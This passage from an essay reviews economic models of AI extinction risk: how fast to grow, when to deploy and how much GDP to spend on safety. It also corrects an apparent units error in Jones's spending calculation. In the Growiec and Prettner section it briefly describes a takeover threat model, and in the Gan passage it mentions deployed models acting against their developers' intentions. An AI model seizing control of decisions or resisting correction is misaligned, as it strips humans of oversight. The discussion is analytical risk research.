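Evidence in the same draft suggests that the first sacrifices are very effective. It cites an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the 1.85 percent chance of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is a 5 percent reduction in risk for less than 0.1 percent of world consumption, which implies a β of 87 or more, at least near today's level of spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to support diminishing returns. But if β were 87 and everything else in the simulation stayed the same,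 the condition for starting sacrifices would already hold in 1949. The result that it is optimal to wait until 2049 therefore depends on setting β at 2, and doesn't support spending nothing today.

The timescale is another difficulty. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter asked why graphs from the earlier model spanned centuries when discussions of AI risk mostly concern the next 20 to 100 years. The newer simulation runs for 400 years, with technology improving at a steady 2 percent. It illustrates how wealth could eventually make a society safe, but it is not a forecast for AI.

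### Danger from development itself

In the simulation, leaping ten years ahead is harmless in itself, which is realistic only if danger comes from having a technology and not from inventing or first using it. The forum glossary entry *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An asteroid strike is a state risk, because the chance of one grows with time. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new state, as when a laboratory creates a new virus or a company trains an AI system whose abilities nobody yet knows.

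The two kinds of risk respond differently to delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to pausing AI development. While it lasts, a pause removes the danger of training stronger models, but the models already in use can still act against their developers' intentions.

In the baseline scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), AI development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and state risk makes up half of the cumulative hazard. If development took twice as long and nobody used the extra time to make the systems safer, state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 percent.

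To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on how fast technology is advancing:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · (dA/dt)^ζ · x^β

The new parameter ζ (zeta) determines whether doing several experiments at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette model, each experiment carries the same risk either way. Doubling the speed of experimentation then doubles the hazard per year but halves the number of years, so cumulative risk does not change. Acceleration raises cumulative risk if ζ is above 1, because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

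A planner's response changes these results. The table shows how the risk from a given advance in technology changes when technology briefly moves twice as fast as usual, with β = 2 and γ = 1.5. A value of 1 means no change.

| ζ | No policy response | Planner already making sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner gives up more consumption that year. Once sacrifices have begun, acceleration lowers risk as long as

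ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1)

which is 5 with these values. Before sacrifices begin, the limit is 1, as it is without a planner. In the published simulation that period includes the present, so the planner's response does nothing to make faster development safer today.

The table also depends on the hazard function's generous assumption that giving up half of consumption for safety for one year reduces the risk from every experiment in progress, no matter how many there are. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, because the same monitoring can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, but protective equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the model as "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk, and think there are probably other plausible models in which acceleration would not lower risk.

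### The growth rate that minimizes risk

If all danger were transition risk, stopping would be safest, because a world without new experiments would have no hazard, but if all danger were state risk, going faster would always be safer. The December 2025 version focuses on worlds with both. In a passage from it quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. There can then be a growth rate beyond which going faster adds more transition risk than it removes in state risk. This rate is always above zero if there is any state risk, since stopping would leave humanity exposed to that risk forever.

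This is little help in deciding whether to speed up or slow down, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world is 100 years from safety at today's speed, and that doubling the speed quadruples the transition hazard per year. Today's total hazard is 0.125 percent a year in both of two cases, but four fifths of it is state risk in the first and transition risk in the second.

| Speed compared with today | Chance of catastrophe, mostly state risk | Chance of catastrophe, mostly transition risk |
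|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 33% | 12% |
| Half | 19% | 10% |
| Same | 12% | 12% |
| Double | 10% | 19% |
| Four times | 12% | 33% |

The growth rate that minimizes risk is positive in both cases, at twice today's rate in the first and half today's rate in the second. Someone who knew only today's total hazard could not tell which case applied.

2PM concludes from the paper that caution should mean steering growth and never slowing it down. The quoted passage supports a narrower conclusion, that stopping permanently is never the safest option in a world that is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the best rate of growth could well be high, because growth also speeds up technological solutions and makes people willing to pay for safety. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Whether the world is below it depends on how much of the danger comes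 from existing technologies and how quickly transition risk rises as growth speeds up.

### When policy is worse than optimal

If x stayed at 1 forever in the published simulation, the hazard would keep growing by 2 percent a year and catastrophe would be certain. Slower growth could postpone catastrophe for a long time but not prevent it. The probability of surviving the next 200 years would be about 7 percent with 2 percent growth, 53 percent with 1 percent growth, and 82 percent if technology stopped advancing.

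Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth eliminates a real chance of indefinite survival. Safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. Policy stays ahead of technology when growth is slow, which keeps cumulative risk finite, but it falls behind when growth is faster, and catastrophe becomes certain.

With the values in their simulation, the planner reduces x by 1.2 percent a year in the long run when technology grows by 2 percent a year. If regulators tightened the rules at that pace and did not adjust when growth increased, growth of 2.4 percent a year would be enough to stop the hazard from falling, and the chance of indefinite survival would drop to zero.

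Temporary failures also lower the probability of survival. Suppose society does nothing about safety until 2099, fifty years after the planner would have started, and then follows the planner's rule. A rough calculation with the simulation's values puts the probability of survival at about 60 percent instead of 65. If society waits a hundred years, the probability is a little over 40 percent.

Delay can also reverse the benefit of the ten-year leap. If society starts acting in 2099 regardless of how rich it is, a leap in 2024 makes every year until then about 22 percent more dangerous. Humanity still skips ten years of risk after 2099, but the leap lowers the probability of survival overall by between one and two percentage points. With a planner, the leap raised that probability by 0.7 percentage points.

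Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the assumption and argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of reaching stricter safety policy sooner. They also note that Shulman and Thornley consider today's policy far from optimal, even for a society that discounts the future at a conventional rate. The draft does not estimate how badly policy fails, and its model does not include competing firms, which might cause such a failure.

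Growth makes the world safer in this model mainly by making regulation severe sooner, so the result is not an argument against regulation. The result also applies only to speeding up technology as a whole. Subsidizing a dangerous technology so that it arrives before the technologies that would make it safe can raise the risk, even under a perfect planner.

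## Jones (2024): how much extinction risk AI-driven growth could justify

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner can always make the world safer by giving up consumption. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, removes that option. Suppose advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. No amount of money or research can lower the 1 percent, so the planner can only decide how long to use the AI.

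The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, but the equations and numbers below come from the November 2023 working paper. Jones chose 10 percent growth, five times the US average over the past 150 years, as a deliberately optimistic assumption about AI. He describes the hazard as "completely made up."

### The stopping rule

Jones simplifies the problem by letting everything happen at once. The planner picks a number of years of AI use, T. All the growth from those years arrives immediately, and so does all the risk. If people survive, they keep the new level of consumption forever. With today's consumption set to 1, a growth rate of g and a hazard rate of δ, this gives

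consumption if people survive = e^(gT)

probability of survival = e^(−δT)

expected utility = e^(−δT) · u(e^(gT))

Population size and the discount rate only multiply expected utility by a constant, so they don't affect the best T.

Leaving AI on a little longer raises consumption at rate g, which adds well-being of g · u′(c) · c. It also risks everything at rate δ, which costs δ · u(c). The planner should continue until the two are equal. Dividing both by δ · u′(c) · c gives the stopping rule:

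v(c) = g/δ

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, g/δ is 10, while v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about 6 today. The planner should therefore run AI until people are rich enough that v(c) reaches 10. This is almost the same rule as in Jones's Russian roulette model, but the payoff is far larger.

### Forty years or four and a half

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln c, so it reaches 10 when ln c is 4. Consumption is then about 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The probability of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

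With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57, times today's level. The planner therefore stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2 percent.

Curvature matters so much because it determines how much the later years of growth add to utility. Under logarithmic utility, every year of 10 percent growth adds the same 0.1, however rich people already are. Forty years take utility from 6 to 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is better than a certain 6. With γ at 2, four and a half years of AI raise utility from 6 to 6.36, and all later growth would add less than 0.64 because utility cannot exceed 7. If a planner with γ at 2 ran AI for 40 years, expected utility would fall to about 4.7, which is 22 percent lower than if the planner never used AI.

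The answer also depends on the hazard. Jones works out the cases of 1 and 2 percent, and the same rule gives the others:

| Hazard while AI is on | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% a year | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% a year | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% a year | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
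| 2% a year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6 times annual consumption, which exceeds 5, so the planner never switches AI on. The planner would do so only if the hazard were below about 1.7 percent, which is 10 percent growth divided by 6. The curvature parameter γ affects when the planner stops using AI, but not whether the planner starts.

In the logarithmic columns, cutting AI's annual extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent nearly doubles the total chance of extinction, because the planner uses the safer AI for much longer. With γ at 2, the planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4 percent, whatever the growth rate and hazard.

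People with the same γ can still disagree, because v(c) rises with consumption. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would start using AI at any hazard below 4 percent a year. Someone with twice the average consumption would use it only if the hazard were no more than 0.8 percent. By this logic wealthy technology executives should be especially cautious, but their γ may be unusually low. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones warns that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

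### Longer lives and infinite growth

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones's second model allows for this. It also lets growth unfold over time, and it replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble: the planner either adopts AI forever, with a one-time chance that everybody dies immediately, or never adopts it. The highest acceptable risk is

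acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

With γ at 2, welfare per person is

welfare = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the death rate plus a discount rate of 1 percent, after allowing for births. The first term is what people would have if they always enjoyed the maximum utility of 7. The second is what they lose because their consumption is finite.

| With γ = 2 | Growth | Death rate | Welfare | Acceptable risk |
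|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 325 | |
| AI speeds up growth | 10% | 1% | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI causes a singularity | Infinite | 1% | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI only halves death rates | 2% | 0.5% | 438 | 26% |
| AI does both | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 29% |

A singularity here means growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite. It is worth surprisingly little, because 10 percent growth already provides two thirds of the possible gain. But if γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and takes it as support for a γ above 1.

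Longer lives are worth far more. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth about a third more. That gain balances a 25 percent chance of losing everything. Even with γ at 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units." Both are chances of dying, so a reduction in one can directly offset an increase in the other.

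This result is stronger when the planner is more patient. If the discount rate, after allowing for births, is −0.45 percent instead of 1 percent, a planner with γ at 2 would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction for a singularity that also halves death rates. Without the fall in death rates, the same planner would accept only 3 percent. The 91 percent figure is so high largely because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

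All these numbers depend on the assumption that people live longer only if they adopt the dangerous AI. If ordinary medicine, or a narrower and safer kind of AI, halved death rates anyway, welfare without the dangerous AI would be 438 instead of 325, and the acceptable risk would fall back to about 4 percent. The death rate in Jones's model also halves on the day of adoption, whereas real treatments take years to test and distribute.

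### Growth from other sources and the option of waiting

In Jones's first model, growth stops when AI is switched off. Houlden (2024) extends the model in a forum post, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, letting consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever AI is off and spreading the risk over the years of use. With γ at 1.01, which is close to logarithmic utility, the planner runs AI for 15 years instead of 37.

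The change matters even more for a cautious planner. With γ at 2 and the same growth and hazard, a direct calculation shows that the planner never switches AI on if the discount rate is below 7 percent. AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction would destroy a future in which people would have grown richer anyway. Jones's answer of four and a half years therefore depends on assuming that incomes would stagnate without AI.

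Houlden also lets the planner postpone AI while researchers make it safer. In one version, the hazard falls by about 10 percent for each year of delay, so a 5-year pause lowers it from 1 to 0.6 percent a year and a 13-year pause to 0.27 percent. In the original results, pausing was optimal only if safety improved quickly and the planner was either patient or had a γ close to 1. On August 14, 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had returned the best choice near its starting point instead of the best choice overall. With new code, pausing is optimal in additional cases, but the post still shows the old table.

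Houlden's post also reports that a six-month pause would lower welfare unless utility has relatively little curvature, a result that deserves similar caution. A direct calculation gives small gains from pausing, about 0.2 percent if γ is 2 and 0.05 percent if γ is 3. This assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth, as in Houlden's example, that the discount rate is 2 percent, and that the pause lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.9 percent a year.

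Waiting can be worthwhile even if it does not make AI safer, because people may learn how dangerous AI is. Jones cites *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be optimal to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible.

The welfare numbers for γ = 2 illustrate why. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have an 8 percent chance of killing everyone (these odds are invented). The average risk is 4 percent, which is below the 4.9 percent cutoff, so adopting AI now gives higher expected welfare (328) than never adopting it (325). But if a year of research would reveal which kind it is, the planner could wait and adopt AI only if it is harmless. Expected welfare would then be 333, even after subtracting the welfare lost to the delay. If the damage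 were reversible, the planner could adopt AI immediately and abandon it as soon as harm appeared.

### Why another model accepts far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction. They break this probability into four steps: AI becomes able to do every valuable task better than people, it takes over the main decisions, and its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start or come to conflict with it later and cannot be corrected. If each of the four has a probability of one half, the probability of extinction is 19 percent.

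They assume that explosive growth is possible only after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner therefore cannot choose explosive growth with people still in charge. The table shows how much risk their planner would accept for growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent, with a 3 percent discount rate. The numbers come from the April 2026 revision.

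| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |

The second row covers a case that Jones leaves out, in which AI benefits people for decades before it kills them. Greater patience has opposite effects in the two rows. With γ at 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction to 69 percent, because most of the benefits of growth lie in the future. But it delays the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from year 42 to year 85, because the years lost to extinction count for more.

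Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5 and conclude that a planner would reject AI unless it were almost completely safe. But this extreme caution comes mostly from how they set the value of life. Jones sets the utility function so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, if γ is 1.5, and almost $2 billion if γ is 2.

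People pay far less than that to avoid small risks of death. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the rest of the example stays the same, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction with γ at 1.5 rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

Their other main result depends less on this choice. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. These figures are the most that people would pay for complete safety. Jones's later paper on spending addresses a separate question, how much safety money can buy. Growiec and Prettner share Jones's worry about who decides. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and they think these people's public behavior suggests an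 exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

### When to deploy if only living people count

Jones's planner gives weight to people not yet born. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now and asks when they should want an AI far more capable than humans. He considers their choice closer to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation than to Russian roulette, because people who refuse the risk will die of something else within a few decades.

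In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A successful AI keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true at any risk below 97 percent. This is Jones's mortality result taken to an extreme, and it depends just as heavily on the medical benefits. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

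Delaying the launch of AI can be worthwhile if AI becomes safer over time. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year from ordinary causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a disastrous launch by roughly that much. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, and the launch still carries a risk of about 19 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years. A 3 percent discount rate lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less.

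A planner who cared only about the survival of humanity would compare the yearly fall in AI risk with the background risk of extinction, since ordinary deaths do not end the species. If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the same calculation without discounting has the planner wait about 29 years and launch when the AI risk is about 1 percent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

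In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a finished system exists, because researchers can then test it. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, the system is ready now and carries a 20 percent risk, which falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months and at 25 percent a year for the following year. The best pause is then 1.3 years.

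Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits cases where the initial risk is low or safety research achieves little, but not cases where the risk is high and falling steadily. Bostrom also cautions that nobody can set the date. Different actors want different things, work could move to less scrupulous developers during a pause, and parties to an agreement could cheat in secret.

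## Jones (2025): what share of GDP to spend on reducing AI risk

In his earlier paper, Jones takes AI's danger as fixed and asks whether to use the AI. In his spending paper, he assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that money can make it safer. He concludes in the March 2025 version that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases, even if future generations' welfare is given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year.

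The calculation behind this conclusion appears to mix units, and correcting it reduces the recommended spending to zero in most of the cases Jones considers. Whether spending is justified then depends mainly on how large the risk is and how much a dollar can reduce it.

### Covid and the value of life

Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, and lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as a result. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If reducing a 0.3 percent risk was worth nearly 4 percent of GDP, reducing the risk from AI might be worth a similar share.

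Jones does not rely much on this comparison. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a Covid mortality rate of 0.44 percent. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out that the incentives also differ. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first, whereas spending to prevent extinction gives the payers no such advantage.

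The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. It implies that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If the danger is 20 years away, people could pay $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person (about $85,000). If it is ten years away, they would pay about 12 percent a year.

These percentages are upper limits on what society should spend, because they assume that the money eliminates the whole risk. The best budget could be far smaller if the money removes only part of the risk.

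### The model

In Jones's model, society spends a share s of GDP on safety every year for T years. Then comes a single gamble, in which everyone dies with probability

δ(s) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−a·s)

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, and φ (phi) is the fraction of it that money can remove. The rest remains however much society spends. The number a measures how effective spending is. To choose it, Jones asks what fraction ξ (xi) of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety, which gives

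a = −T · ln(1 − ξ)

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the gamble, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, a is 6.93. In slides presented in August 2025, Jones stated the assumption more plainly, saying that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Another year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money could lower it below 0.5 percent.

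Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left to live but will have only 30 when the gamble comes, so Jones reduces the value by a quarter. After discounting at 1 percent a year, the value of a life, W, is about 122 years of consumption.

Jones sets the curvature of utility at 2 and finds the best s from the first-order condition

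e^(a·s) = a · φ · δ₀ · W · (1 − s)²

As spending rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, and the best budget is where they meet.

The same equation shows when to spend nothing. If s is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is a · φ · δ₀ · W, the dollar value of the safety that the first dollar buys. If that value is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. With the baseline values in Jones's equation, it is about 4.2, so spending looks well worth it. It would drop below 1 if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

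### The published results

The baseline solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Case | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
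| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Five years until the gamble | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the gamble | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best safety budget is smaller when spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline. If spending does little to reduce risk, the money is better spent on consumption. If it is very effective, a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction in risk.

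The last row adds one future generation the same size as the present one. Each future life is worth twice as much as a present one because none of it has been lived yet. Adding just this one generation nearly doubles the budget.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw them at random from the ranges above. The best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4 percent. If future generations don't count but the initial risk can be anything up to 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent.

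### Checking the units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point. With a life worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.4 years of consumption per person, about a quarter of the cost. (GDP and consumption are equal in the model when there is no safety spending.) Even eliminating the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only 1.2 years of consumption, which is less than the cost.

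The cause seems to be that the model measures income in two different units. In the risk function, an income of 1 means everything society earns in ten years, so a footnote describes one year's GDP as 1/T. In the value of life, an income of 1 means one year's consumption, which is why a life is worth 180. The first-order condition combines the two, so it overstates the benefit of safety by a factor of ten. Jones's introductory arithmetic avoids the problem by spreading the $100,000 over 10 or 20 years before comparing it with annual GDP.

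Measuring both sides in years of consumption means dividing the right side by T:

e^(a·s) = (a/T) · φ · δ₀ · W · (1 − s)²

The original equation reproduces Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP. The corrected equation gives zero, because the first dollar spent buys only 42 cents' worth of safety. Eleven of the twelve cases in the table also give zero. In the one closest to breaking even, spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk, and the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth of safety. Only the case with a future generation still justifies spending, and its budget falls from 29.5 to 4.9 percent of GDP.

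The simulation results change just as much. With the same ranges of inputs, an approximate calculation gives a best budget of zero in about 85 percent of cases and at least 1 percent of GDP in about 12 percent. The average best budget is about half a percent of GDP. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, some spending is worthwhile in about half of the cases.

The same mistake affects a shorter calculation in the paper, which multiplies three numbers to find a minimum budget:

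s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The 1.8 percent is a one-time payment, measured as a share of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 0.18 percent a year. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8 percent with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, which illustrates how loosely the evidence constrains these numbers.

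The 15.8 percent figure would be roughly right, with matching units, if society paid it once instead of every year and if a tenth of a year's GDP were enough to halve the removable risk. But these assumptions contradict both the stated budget and the August slides, in which halving the removable risk takes a full year's GDP.

Jones's January 2025 draft already contained the same inputs and the same 15.8 percent, and the August slides repeat the simulation results. The abstract of the Jones (2025) chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* still recommends at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that recommendation and the 8 percent average. None of these mentions a correction. Chevalier does not raise the problem, and other papers have repeated the conclusion. For example, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*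 (2025) cites the 1 percent estimate without qualification.

### How large the risk would have to be

In the corrected model, with the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending on AI safety becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and a budget of 1 percent of GDP is justified at about 2.6 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP a year. It reaches Jones's 15.8 percent when the risk is 10 percent.

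Jones chose the range from 0 to 2 percent to be conservative. Someone who accepted the survey's median of 5 percent and expected all of that risk within ten years would still want a very large budget. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at a conference in July 2025, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions whether the survey deserves this much trust. He lists several biases that could distort people's estimates of small probabilities, and quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the survey's questions are framed from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

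Lashkari also asks what a planner who does not trust any single estimate should do. One approach is to prepare for the worst plausible probabilities. This could raise or lower the best budget, because the worst case includes both a high risk, which is a reason to spend more, and safety measures that barely work, which is a reason to spend less.

### How much risk a dollar removes

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Jones has no data behind the assumption that a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and his July slides end by asking what evidence exists on the question. With an initial risk of 1 percent, the corrected model gives very different answers depending on how much money it takes to halve the removable risk:

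| Spending that halves the removable risk | Safety bought by the first dollar | Best budget, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's GDP (baseline) | $0.42 | 0 | 1% |
| One third of a year's GDP | $1.27 | 1.0% | 0.90% |
| One tenth | $4.23 | 2.0% | 0.62% |
| One thirtieth | $12.70 | 1.2% | 0.54% |
| One hundredth | $42 | 0.5% | 0.51% |

As safety spending becomes more effective, the budget rises to a little over 2 percent of GDP and then shrinks, because very effective measures soon remove nearly all the risk that money can remove. So with a 1 percent risk and no weight on future generations, Jones's "at least 1 percent" can be right if safety spending is between about 3 and 40 times as effective as he assumes. No level of effectiveness justifies the 8 and 16 percent budgets unless the risk is higher, lives are worth more, or money can remove more of the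 risk.

Nobody can run an experiment to find out which row is closest to the truth. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a forum post about how philanthropists might set funding standards, rates randomized trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, another forum post, reports that nobody has measured how much safety research helps. It uses a forum commenter's guess that each doubling of the total research done so far lowers the risk by 5 to 10 percent of its current level.

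That guess implies that early spending is extremely effective and later spending much less so, whereas in Jones's model the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the hundredth billion. The doubling rule seems more realistic for a young field, which presumably tries its best ideas first.

Suppose the world has spent $1 billion on AI safety so far (an invented figure), the risk is 1 percent, and each doubling of total spending lowers the risk by 5 percent of its current level. If we count only American lives, at their discounted value of about $6.8 million each, it is worth doubling the total ten times, to about $1 trillion, which would lower the risk to about 0.6 percent. The final total is similar if the starting point is $10 billion or if each doubling lowers the risk by 10 percent.

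Spread over ten years, $1 trillion is $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1 percent of US GDP. Jones (2026) calls this figure "easy to justify" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May 2026. By the value-of-life arithmetic, spending $100 billion once is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 23,000. That seems a modest requirement, but whether any particular program would meet it is still a guess. The doubling rule also has to hold while spending grows a thousandfold, and it is hard to believe a field could grow that much in a decade without wasting a lot of the money.

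Spending could even increase the risk. In the forum thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a commenter asks how much risk reduction per dollar Jones assumed, and observes that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of having increased it. Jones's risk function excludes this possibility by assuming that more spending always reduces risk.

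It is also unclear what counts as spending. Lashkari notes that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how quickly companies develop it. If the most effective measure is to slow down, society gives up growth, and no safety budget would record that loss. Jones's model cannot include it because income in the model does not depend on how fast AI progresses.

Estimates that ignore how effective the spending would be are much larger. Growiec and Prettner calculate that their planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year even at the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses most talk of extinction. Actual safety spending is close to zero, and they call the underinvestment "colossal." But their figure is again the price of complete safety, and a planner might reasonably pay much less for a small reduction in risk.

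### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, is the best-developed attempt to name specific measures and add up their costs, and it considers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 percent.

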